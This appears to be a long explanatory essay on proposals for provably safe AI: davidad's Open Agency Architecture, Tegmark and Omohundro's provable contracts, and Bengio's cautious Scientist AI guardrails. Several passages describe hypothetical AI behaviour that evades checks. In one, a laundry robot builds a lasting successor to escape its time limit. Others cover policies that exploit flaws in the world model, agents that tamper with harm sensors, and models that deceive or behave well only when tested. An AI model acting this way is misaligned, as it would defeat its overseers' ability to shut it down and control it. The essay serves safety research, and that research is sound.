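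### Can people understand a good enough model?

One worry raised in the comments on his post was that any useful neural network will contain more than anyone understands. Davidad accepted this for policies, but said that people could leave anything they didn't understand out of the world model. He found this much more plausible than extracting all the knowledge in a trained network.

For this to work, the parts left out of the model must not matter much. Davidad expected the modellers mostly to consolidate science that people already understand. He guessed that even a very intelligent system could not settle most open questions in physics from known data, so it could not easily deduce a truer theory and exploit the differences from the model. The new ideas would come at the planning stage, where AI systems would do engineering much faster than people can.

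Kolly and Segerie add that the model could start at quantum chemistry and ignore deeper physics, because a policy that passes the check would be too cautious to attempt risky physics experiments. A commenter with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry replied under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that even this is far out of reach. Researchers can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor, and simulating how quantum effects move the atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. If an AI system designed a tiny machine that relied on a subtle effect, the usual approximations might miss it.

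The model could instead mark such effects as unknown, so that the checker rejects any plan that depends on them. That would preserve safety but rule out some useful inventions. The chemist didn't think the problem made the whole plan unworkable either. He suggested that the AI system write recipes for experiments and that people carry them out under strict isolation, which would reintroduce testing into a plan meant to replace it with proof.

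Another commenter raised a similar problem about computers. Suppose people want only a screen that correctly shows which program is running. An AI system might tamper with it through a zero-day, a software flaw that the defenders don't know about. The commenter asked whether the world model would have to include every such flaw, or whether people would have to verify all their hardware and software first.

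The best reply in the thread was that the checker can reject any action it can't rule out as an attack. The commenter agreed that this is easier than proving that the computer has no flaws, but doubted that any formal method could rule out attacks and still let the AI system do useful work. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless plan with 50 steps passes about 0.5% of the time. If it wrongly rejects 1%, the plan passes about 60% of the time. Training would favor actions that the checker can easily clear, which should help, but perhaps not for tasks that require complicated software.

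Kolly and Segerie report that davidad expected the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, and that the modellers would review 2 million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information. With 5 billion dollars, roughly what the collider cost to build, they could spend 2,500 dollars on each paper. That may be enough to read and translate them, especially if AI systems do most of it. But this would leave no money for verified computers or for running the simulation, and the commenter with the zero-day example thought the expense of verified computers alone would refute the estimate. Another commenter guessed that the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6.

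As far as Kolly and Segerie knew in 2023, nobody had run even a small simulation using infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind davidad's credal sets. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its originators, told them that only three people fully understood it. The experts who would have to review the model might therefore struggle with the language it was written in.

### Protecting hearing without understanding music

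Davidad's analogy for the second premise was a limit on noise. A person who knows nothing about music can still protect listeners' hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. In the form he wanted, the feature would be

f = min(0, 80 − L),

where L is the loudest level in decibels. At 75 decibels f is 0, and at 95 it is −15. The limit is incomplete as a description of good music, since silence satisfies it perfectly, but it may be sufficient for protecting hearing from noise.

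For human survival, he hoped to find a property Q that fits between two others:

everything people would endorse after ideal reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

Q would be much easier to write down than a complete ethics and would still exclude extinction. His main candidate came from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries. A boundary is roughly what statisticians call a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside of something has to pass. For a person, it might include the skin and the senses. The specification would forbid the AI system from crossing such boundaries.

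According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad accepted that this would leave out a lot. The system could protect people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside the boundary, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside it. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, from August 2023, he proposed giving humanity more time by specifying the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water.

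Boundaries seem less suited to some of the catastrophes that davidad feared. An AI system could talk people into adopting its goals, or buy up the economy through legal purchases, without crossing the boundary of anyone's body. The commenter with the zero-day example had no idea how to begin proving that a statement won't persuade people in ways they would have objected to beforehand. Q would need to include boundaries around minds and institutions, which are much harder to define than a body's.

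A more general objection was to using formal specifications at all. People have no formal list in their heads of what they want, so they can only judge such a list informally, and they are bad at reading formal statements even a few hundred lines long. On this view, one might as well use their informal judgment directly. Davidad answered that informal judgment is inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and that he wanted only a conservative rule against the worst outcomes. He hoped that the right concepts would make the rule surprisingly short. He also cited Google's several billion lines of code, saying that at least three people had reviewed every line. He added that AI assistants could help, as long as nobody treated their explanations as a substitute for understanding the specification.

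The comparison with Google is only partly reassuring, because programmers find many of their mistakes by running the code and seeing what breaks, whereas this specification would have to be right before anyone used it.

How long the specification must hold also matters. Davidad was optimistic about finding requirements that keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution, but his post suggested that the top-level policy might run for decades. Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to rely on a partial solution for that long while the system carries out a plan with enormous influence. The noise limit could also fail over longer periods. Guidance on safe listening typically allows 80 decibels for about 40 hours a week because damage accumulates, so a level that does no harm in a month could still cause hearing loss if someone is constantly exposed to it over a lifetime.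 Over decades, a listener could also go deaf from an infection, which no noise limit would prevent.

### Can a checker keep up?

Davidad believed the third premise mainly because he thought untrusted AI systems could safely speed up the model checker. The checker also works with the entire network, including the parts no human can interpret.

He had a plan for testing whether AI guidance would help. Existing checkers choose their next step using rules written by programmers. Developers would record what those rules do on many problems, train a language model to imitate them, and replace the rules with the model. They would then train the model further by rewarding it for solving problems, with larger rewards for faster solutions.

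Kolly and Segerie also pointed to recent progress. By their account, the best methods could verify a network of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. This is a ten-thousandfold increase, or slightly more than sixfold a year. If that growth had continued, verifiers could handle over a billion neurons by 2026.

These numbers are a poor guide to whether the premise is true, because the difficulty of a proof also depends on what it establishes. Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns image classifiers, and a typical result is that no slight change to the pixels of one image will change its label. Such a proof covers a single pass through the network. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects its next input, so the checker has to follow the consequences over many steps. If each step splits every case in two, there are about a million cases after 20 steps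 and a trillion after 40. Checkers group similar cases to avoid listing them all, but coarser groups give looser bounds.

In 2023, model checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning worked only in simple environments, and Kolly and Segerie were unsure whether it could scale up within a few years. One existing tool, COOL-MC, could prove properties of agents that play Atari games. ARIA, the British agency that later funded davidad's work, still gave Atari games as an example of a more advanced environment in a call for prototypes quoted under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. In 2026, verification still appears to be far from what the architecture requires. Verifiers can prove narrow properties of particular networks, but no publicly known proof shows that a leading language model, or a policy of similar ability, meets a safety requirement in a broad model of the world.

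One commenter in that thread thought davidad was aiming for "infeasible rigor". The commenter guessed that the full plan was meant to give more than 95% confidence of success, and that about 80% was achievable by using a less precise model and testing the AI system in many simulated worlds. But the 80% was an informal estimate, and davidad wanted a bound that others could check.

### Does a time limit remove the incentive to stay on?

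An example illustrates the argument for time limits. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry. The best folding is worth 10 points more than the worst, and shutting down properly afterwards is worth 1,000. If the robot can make shutdown certain, it won't choose a plan with less than a 99% chance of shutdown, because it would lose more than 10 points on average from the shutdown reward and gain at most 10 from better folding. In general, if the shutdown reward is C times the most that the task could add, the best plan shuts down with probability at least 1 − 1/C.

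However, a reader pointed out that the robot might still build a second AI system that lasts for years and gathers resources, then promise some of those resources to anyone who helps with the laundry in the next ten minutes. Davidad agreed. His method avoids only the extra incentive that designers create when they reward an agent forever, and it doesn't remove incentives like this one, which come from the robot's surroundings.

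Readers also questioned the assumption that shutdown can be certain. If the most reliable method leaves a 0.1% chance of failure, removing that chance is worth 1 point to the robot, so it has a reason to leave something running that will make sure it is off. Davidad guessed that this would rarely justify the effort of building another AI system, as long as designers don't make the shutdown reward too large. A critic replied that this assumes building one takes the AI system a lot of effort, which may not be true of a very capable system.

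Davidad's confidence seems reasonable for the small agents, which have little time or power. The top-level policy is supposed to change the world, so it has many more opportunities to leave something dangerous behind. People would have to prove that it won't, and that proof relies on the other three premises.

### Would a false premise show up in time?

Davidad claimed that if a premise failed, the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". In a later discussion, he said the most likely failure was paralysis, where the system does nothing. This is plausible when the checker can't find a proof, because nobody then deploys the policy. But each of the other premises can fail without anyone noticing.

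| Premise | A failure people would probably notice | A failure they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Sufficiency | Reviewers can't follow the model, or it contradicts known data | The model omits something that matters only once the policy acts |
| Deontic Sufficiency | No policy can meet all the requirements | A policy meets them all and causes a disaster that nobody listed |
| Model-Checking Feasibility | The checker runs for years and finds no proof | An error in the checker, which is unlikely if people have verified it |
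| Time-Bounded Optimization | Agents keep running past their limits in simulation | The top-level policy creates something that outlasts it |

The modellers' search for surprising futures would help when the model allows futures that can't happen. But if the model wrongly assumes that a dam can't crack, searching the model won't reveal the flood that could follow. Comparing the model with past data may not reveal the mistake either, because a powerful policy will do things that nobody has done before.

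Even a low rate of missed mistakes could be too high. Suppose a first draft of the world model has 200 serious omissions and reviewers have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

The first two premises are about whether a good enough model and specification are feasible. Even if they are, people could build bad ones and mistake them for good ones. Davidad's claim therefore works well for the third premise but is too optimistic about the first two, where a mistake can produce a valid proof based on an inaccurate model of the world or the wrong requirements.

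### The whole problem in one component

Nate Soares had already criticised Drexler's idea of dividing AI into services. He expected either that the separate services would be too weak to matter, or that one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)". Davidad quoted this under his own post as an objection Soares would probably make to the OAA.

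He replied that the component in question was the planning step, which formal specifications and model checking would direct at the right objective. He didn't mind the charge that he was avoiding the central problem, if that problem was building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever, since he meant the OAA only as a stopgap.

Another commenter, Soares, objected that this was the wrong standard. He thought the central problem was building a system that gains a lot of new understanding, in whatever fields an impressive task requires, without killing anyone. He warned that proposals like this one can become a shell game, in which the part that has large effects on the world always seems to be somewhere else. Davidad answered that it was in the planning step, where the engineering happens. The answer is clear, but it confirms that Soares was right about where the danger lies.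 Their disagreement is then about whether a proof can contain that danger.

Soares restated part of the plan as a logical statement to prove about the strawberry task, and listed what he called obvious difficulties. One was that finding a policy that satisfies the statement is essentially the task of building and aligning a general AI. Another was that anything able to find such a policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

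The second difficulty can arise even if no AI system intends harm. Suppose one candidate policy in a billion does the task safely, while one in a million passes the check only because of a flaw in the world model. A search that stops at the first policy to pass has about a 99.9% chance of stopping at one that depends on the flaw. Checking the proof again won't help, because the proof is correct. A stronger search finds more flaws, possibly in parts of the model that people had no reason to examine.

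Davidad's point about untrusted guidance doesn't fully answer this. An AI system that tells the checker where to look can affect only how fast the checker works, but one that searches for policies affects which policy people end up with. Participants also discussed keeping the system's behavior close to the average of all acceptable behaviors, which would limit how much a hostile search could achieve through its choice of policy. In the example, however, nearly all the policies that pass the check exploit the flaw, so their average would be no safer.

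Credal sets are the main defence, since some models in the set may not have the flaw. Soares thought the proposal relied heavily on this defence. If it worked, he said, there should be a tiny example in which only mild policies pass, and davidad agreed that he ought to produce one. Davidad also agreed with a reader who wanted to begin with worlds far simpler than ours. A toy version of the video game *Super Mario* using credal sets was among the first projects on his list, but in a later review, one of the two people who wrote the 2023 explanation complained that nobody had built it after two years.

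Soares still thought a statement of this form would be worth having, even if it couldn't withstand a superintelligent adversary. He was sceptical of davidad's technical hopes but gave him credit for having a plan that might be feasible if those hopes worked out.

### Cost, timing and politics

Kolly and Segerie opened their conclusion with "This plan is crazy", then argued that the plan was worth pursuing because the problem is so hard. One of their main concerns was that the major AI companies would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power.

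The plan would also come late. It needs AI systems that can formalise much of human science, and Kolly and Segerie thought such systems would be more capable than ones that can publish papers at a leading machine-learning conference. They considered the ability to publish such papers the threshold for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. People would therefore need to coordinate worldwide to hold off on recursive self-improvement until they finished the model. So Kolly and Segerie suspected that OpenAI's plan at the time, to have AI systems help with alignment research, was more realistic. But they added that davidad's plan, if it failed, would at least not destroy the world through an AI race.

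They also worried that the plan needed so many parts to work. If the four premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. At 90% each, it would be 66%. One supporter in the comments, who had spent more than 20 hours discussing the plan with davidad, gave it a 10–20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to ever larger language models within a couple of years, but still planned to devote his own time and resources to it.

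The bargaining step raises political questions that computation cannot settle. Kolly and Segerie asked whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, how much weight each would have, and who would calculate their gains and losses. Changing the weights can reverse the result. A policy worth 10 to one group and −4 to another has a total value of 6 if the groups count equally, but −2 if the second group counts three times as much.

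Davidad acknowledged that someone would have to decide who gets the most bargaining power, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. He thought the plan would make cooperation easier in other respects. Rivals might prefer a joint project to a race if they knew how they would share control of the result, and different companies could build different components, as countries did for the International Space Station. One commenter described the design as several boxes around a possibly hostile AI system, and thought its technical problems were daunting but coordination was the bigger obstacle.

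The roadmap that davidad contributed to Kolly and Segerie's post set deadlines for this. Small research projects would start in the third quarter of 2023, and companies would begin their own projects by the end of that year. The companies would make formal commitments in late 2024 or 2025, or by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would follow by 2029. To win the companies over, he wanted a public position paper by many authors, backed by "legendary names".

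## Provably compliant systems and cautious scientist AI

In 2023, while davidad was looking for well-known coauthors, two other proposals resembled his. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro wanted dangerous machines to be built so that they would not act without a proof of safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the Université de Montréal, wanted an AI system to consider many theories of the world and reject any action that could cause serious harm under a plausible one.

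### The case for relying on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro don't try to predict what an AI system will want. Like people who design locks, they assume that someone will attack, and that the attacker may be smarter than they are. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will probably overtake the best human hackers, and some of them will be hostile or work for hostile people.
2. An AI system's computations endanger people only if they lead to harmful actions, so people can protect themselves by controlling which actions are possible.
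3. If a control has a flaw, a capable enough system may find it, and a hostile one will use it.
4. If no proof exists that a control is safe, it has a flaw.
5. Without a proof, people have to rely on beliefs and evidence, and a clever adversary can manipulate both.
6. People therefore need controls that come with proofs, written out so that a machine can check them.

An AI system might persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard a weapon, or behave well whenever someone tests it, but these tactics would not help it get a false statement past a sound proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore think proof can constrain an adversary more intelligent than its guards. They consider the usual training with human feedback inadequate for this purpose, and cite a result that if training makes a bad behavior rarer without removing it, some prompts will still trigger it.

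The claim that an unprovable control must have a flaw comes from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. Under the completeness theorem, anything true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof, so if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation that violates it. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computer has only finitely many states.

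### From software to hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code to physical machines. A processor would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and a drone or a DNA synthesiser would check each action against a formal rule before carrying it out. They call such a rule, together with the secure hardware that enforces it, a "provable contract". Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

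Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and releases it from drones. Under their scheme, the design program would produce nothing without a proof that the result was safe for people. The data centre wouldn't run an uncertified program, and the synthesiser and drones would each need a proof before starting. The group would have to defeat all of these controls. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

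Hardware could also enforce a shutdown. A processor might run only while it keeps receiving cryptographic tokens that soon expire, so a regulator could stop it by withholding new ones. Davidad's time limits work through an agent's reward, so they depend on the agent having the incentives its designers intended. An agent on this processor would stop regardless of its incentives, as long as it couldn't forge tokens or move to another machine.

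Many of these rules would be hard to write. A synthesiser could check that an order contains no long stretch of DNA from a list of known pathogens. But proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a formal model of human biology, which nobody has. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people can start with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials.

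Tegmark and Omohundro describe a hardware attack in which someone adds a tiny capacitor to a chip during manufacture. Each time a rare instruction runs, the capacitor charges a little, and when it is full it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logical design would miss this, because the capacitor isn't in the design. They suggest protected factories, chips that are easier to inspect, and sensors that erase a device's cryptographic keys when they detect tampering. However, an attacker could then disable the device by deliberately triggering the sensors. Their list of unsolved problems includes building sensors that provably detect every physically possible attack and bounding the error from using a mathematical model to represent a physical device.

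### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of producing programs that come with proofs into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code meets it. Machine learning is already better than people at many kinds of discovery. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and hope that AI will take over the coding and proving, which are currently the hard parts.

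Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro expect proof search to get much faster once AI systems can break a proof into smaller goals. If finding a proof of length n means trying 2^n possibilities, a proof of length 40 takes about a trillion attempts, while two proofs of length 20 take about two million in total.

Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the verified systems will be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. In their view, networks are powerful because they are easy to train. A small change to one of a network's numerical settings usually makes the output slightly better or worse, so training can improve the network step by step, whereas a small change to a program often breaks it. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, so developers could then extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

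Sorting shows how this might work. Researchers train a network on jumbled lists until it can sort them, then study its internals and write down the algorithm they find as a short program. They prove that for any list, the program returns the same items in sorted order. They then throw the network away. The extraction doesn't have to be faithful, because the proof is about the program. If the researchers misread the network, they may get a program they can't prove correct, but they won't get a false guarantee.

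An AI system might write such a program itself, as physicists use an equation to express their sense of how objects fall. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AI about as capable as a human could do this for everything it knows, and by then it might be too late. They propose instead that a second AI system examine the first one's network, automating the field of mechanistic interpretability.

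Sorting has a short algorithm, but nobody knows whether translation or conversation does. A neural network that translates well may depend on a vast number of small facts about how people use words. A program that replaced it would have to contain those facts too, and could be just as hard to understand. For language models, Tegmark and Omohundro could point only to early progress in finding recurring circuits and modules, and nobody appears to have converted a whole leading model into verified code since.

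### Is it the only path?

The paper's title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", but the text is more cautious, describing them in one place as "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk and in another as what "may be" the only guaranteed solution. If a guarantee has to be a proof, the last claim is true almost by definition, so the more interesting claim is that anything less than a proof will fail.

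A device with just 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. If it is safe in all of them, a proof of this exists despite Gödel's theorem, because one could in principle check each state in turn. But the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to write down, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that the device has a flaw.

A flaw can also exist without being usable. Someone guessing at a lock with a 256-bit key has about a one in 10^77 chance of opening it, so "nobody gets in without the key" is strictly false, yet the lock is secure. Tegmark and Omohundro's own contracts rely on cryptographic signatures, which are secure in this weaker sense. Security proofs for signatures also generally assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Nobody has proved those assumptions, and people believe them mainly because many clever attempts to solve the problems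 have failed, which is the kind of evidence the argument was supposed to do without.

Tegmark and Omohundro also compare their scheme to drug regulation, where companies have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe, although companies do that with clinical trials rather than proofs.

Even if proof is the only path to safe AI, it may not work. *On Controllability of AI* suggests that once systems become extremely complex, proving anything non-trivial about them is "most likely impossible". This is too pessimistic about simple properties, such as whether a program can run without a valid signature, but it may well be right about whether the program's advice will turn out to be good for people.

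The scheme would also need global standards that bind every maker of powerful hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro think it would be worth trillions of dollars, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion when the world economy produces about $105 trillion a year. Their argument for the scheme is convincing for locks, processors and laboratory equipment, where the rules are short and an attacker is likely. It doesn't show that the scheme is the only way to keep an AI system under control.

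### Bengio changes direction

Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on neural networks. In 2023 he became one of the most prominent people warning about them. The Logic, in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, describes him as the lead signatory of an open letter that asked companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, which they did not do. He also signed a statement that year on the risk of extinction from AI. He later told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, "I should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier."

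In *AI Scientists*, a technical proposal published on 7 May 2023, Bengio suggested building AI systems that explain the world but don't act in it. He modelled them on an ideal scientist who reads everything, runs no experiments and forms theories that fit the observations. People would use the theories to develop drugs or understand the climate, and they would decide what to do. Since such a system would have no goals, he argued, nobody would have to align its goals with ours. He suggested banning powerful autonomous AI systems unless someone had proved them safe.

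The difficulty is that people can ask such a system how to achieve something and have a computer carry out the answer automatically. Bengio later revised the post to distinguish an "AI Scientist", which only generates theories, from an "AI Agent", which uses them to answer questions. He acknowledged that an AI Agent could direct actions if the question included a goal and sensor readings.

Bengio's revised post also adds a section on quantitative safety guarantees, in which he proposed checking each action beforehand and rejecting it if the probability of major harm exceeds a very small limit. That December, he gave a talk on obtaining such guarantees, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio, 2023). Over the year, he had moved from proposing AI systems that don't act in the world to proposing controls on their actions.

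### Keeping several theories in play

In February 2024, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* turned this idea into a research programme. Bengio worries that ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data when many fit equally well, so the resulting system can be confidently wrong about something very important.

His alternative is Bayesian inference over theories. Each theory H starts with a prior probability that depends on its length, for example in proportion to 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits needed to write it down. After the system sees data D, the posterior probability is

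P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H),

where P(D | H) is how probable the data are if H is true. Suppose theory A is three bits shorter than theory B, which makes it eight times as probable at first, and the data are 1.125 times as probable under A. A is then nine times as probable as B. If they are the only two theories, A has probability 0.9 and B has probability 0.1.

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action that has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm if A is true and a 50% chance if B is true. There are several ways to judge the action.

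| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the theories | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% | about 5.1% |
| Find the largest joint probability of a theory and harm | 0.1 × 50% | 5% |
| Use the risk under the most worrying plausible theory | Risk under B | 50% |

With a limit of 10%, only the last rule, the cautious one, rejects the action. If the probabilities of the theories are right, the chance of harm is 5.1%, and the cautious rule's estimate of 50% is far too high. But one of the theories is true, and if it is B, the chance of harm is 50%. The cautious rule gives an upper bound that holds whichever theory is true.

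Bengio's description of his idea fits the last rule, which forbids an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. But the formula in his post compares the limit with the joint probability of a theory and harm, which can be much less cautious. Suppose each of a hundred theories has probability 1% and puts the risk of harm at 50%. The joint probability is only 0.5% for each theory, so a limit of 1% would allow an action that has a 50% chance of causing harm.

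Like davidad's credal sets, the cautious rule is based on the worst case. But Bengio weights the theories and uses the weights to decide which are plausible, so a theory is excluded once the evidence makes it implausible. He would treat the meaning of "harm" the same way. People would describe the harm they care about in ordinary language, perhaps starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the system would consider every plausible interpretation.

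Nobody can list all the theories, so Bengio wants to train a large neural network to estimate the probabilities. The network might include implausible theories, which would make the system too cautious, but missing a good theory would be much worse. If the network omitted B, the system would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the action. Sampling theories from the network wouldn't reveal the gap, because it would almost never produce B. Bengio suggests using a second, more exploratory generator to look for missing theories. He would also make sure that the system includes every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss only those that people have missed too.

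"Convergent" in the title means that the estimate should approach a true upper limit on the risk as computing power grows. More computation brings the network closer to the probabilities that the data justify, but it doesn't show which theory is true. In the example, B would stay at 0.1 even with unlimited computation, and only new data could change that.

### The harm bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (August 2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved several versions of the bound. The proofs assume that there is a list of theories that includes the true one, that the true theory has a prior probability above zero, and that the calculations are exact.

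Their simplest result is for independent observations that all come from the same source. Write P(H) for a theory's posterior probability and h(H) for the risk of the action under it. The guardrail picks the theory C for which P × h is largest and uses h(C) as its estimate. If T is the true theory, then

P(C) × h(C) ≥ P(T) × h(T),

because C has the largest product. With enough data, T becomes the most probable theory and stays there, so P(T) ≥ P(C). The inequality can then hold only if h(C) ≥ h(T), which means that the estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

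The theorem guarantees this only from some unspecified point on. Suppose B is true but misleading early data leave it with a probability of only 0.1%. B's product is then 0.05%, while A's is almost 0.1%, so the guardrail picks A and reports a risk of 0.1% when the true risk is 50%.

An agent's observations are also rarely independent, since each action affects what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues therefore proved a second result that doesn't require independence. Without independence, the true theory may never become the most probable one, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If δ is 0.05, a true theory with a prior of 1% has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%.

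The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the two-theory example, B counts if α is at most 0.1, and the guardrail then reports 50%. With a higher α, only A counts, and the guardrail reports 0.1%. The theorem is that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk among the plausible theories is at least the true risk at all times and for every action.

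This is a strong result, but it requires a very small α. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, which is very short for a theory of the world, its prior under Bengio's formula is around 10^(−30). For 95% confidence, α would have to be below about 4 × 10^(−32). A bizarre theory with a trillionth of the probability would then count as plausible and could block a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first of their open problems.

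They also consider what happens if an agent tampers with the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two theories. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both, so it can block the first tampering attempt if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

### The exploding bandit

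Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game simple enough for exact calculations. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers on a machine, each described by ten yes-or-no features. The agent has to learn from experience which features affect a lever's average reward, and each of the 1,024 possible sets of features is a theory. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, which mimics a conflict between profit and safety. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

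With a small α, the cautious guardrail prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and the agent often blew itself up. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. When α was large, the cautious guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding. The results are consistent with the theory but give little reason to prefer the cautious rule to averaging, even in a game where the list of theories is complete.

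The researchers also tried a guardrail that was given the true theory. It allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of an explosion. The limit for each action must therefore be far stricter than the overall risk people would accept.

Because the guardrail's risk estimates are approximate, an agent might also learn to find actions whose risk they underestimate. Soares had made the same point about searching for policies that pass davidad's checker.

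### Scientist AI and LawZero

In 2025 Bengio and his team set out a fuller design, now called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) wrote that Scientist AI could monitor other companies' agents and block dangerous actions. That June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. The nonprofit said it was founded in response to evidence that leading models were developing dangerous behaviors such as deception and self-preservation (LawZero, 2025).

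The cautious guardrail depends on its predictor, which might have learned goals of its own and lie about the risks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this danger, starting with the training data. A language model trained on a novel in which a robot begs people not to switch it off learns to write such pleas. The Scientist AI's data would record only that a certain author wrote the words, and the predictor would have to explain why the author wrote them. The data would keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X is true", so people could ask the predictor what is true and not just what someone would say.

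The second precaution, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Suppose a system predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails because the prediction made customers panic. If developers kept whichever version of the system had the best record after release, they would favor self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio and colleagues therefore train and select the predictor only on a fixed set of data.

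Their main theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C, so if R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, it is at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated lies, and that C is small because nothing in training favors those lies.

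These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C for a real system. The theorem itself is mostly routine, so the safety case depends on the arguments that R and C are small. The paper proposes no finished method for preparing the data, and it doesn't settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant dangers. It also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

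The guardrail has also changed, and now compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. If the risk is 5.1% from answering and 0.1% from staying silent, answering makes the odds of harm about 54 times higher, so a limit of ten would block the answer. The 5.1% is an average over theories, and the 2026 paper relies on that average being honest, whereas the 2024 paper used the most worrying plausible theory.

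Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". In September 2026, Bengio's LawZero announced 300 million Canadian dollars in backing from Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing capacity in Canada.

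### A proof about a device and a bound that converges

Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee applies to a device. For example, a manufacturer might prove that its DNA synthesiser never starts without a valid signature. The proof covers every possible order, and any customer can check it. Once a checker has accepted the proof, more computing power does not strengthen the guarantee. The proof can still give false assurance if someone has altered the hardware or if the people who sign orders make bad decisions.

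Bengio's guarantee applies to individual actions. His guardrail would estimate the probability that a particular action leads to harm, which is closer to what people want to know. But his theorems assume exact probabilities, and a real network only approximates them. Suppose a network estimates the risk at 0.1% today, but with ten times the computing power it finds a theory it had missed and estimates 50%. The first figure was not an upper limit on the risk, and the user could not have known that from the figure alone. A promise that the estimate will eventually converge is much weaker than a proof available now, unless someone can also limit the error at each stage.

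The two could work together, with the hardware ensuring that no order bypasses the guardrail and the guardrail judging dangers that nobody knows how to specify formally. A determined attacker would then look for the guardrail's mistakes. If it wrongly approves one dangerous design in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, someone who submits 10,000 such designs has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The synthesiser would also need to limit repeated attempts.

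Each side also wanted something the other was working on. Tegmark and Omohundro listed proving limits on probabilities as an unsolved problem. Bengio thought it would be "even better" to replace his statistical search for worrying theories with a mathematical proof that none exist above the limit. He credited this approach to his collaborator David Dalrymple, whose programme at ARIA was about to begin.

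## How seventeen authors came together and what their 2024 paper defined

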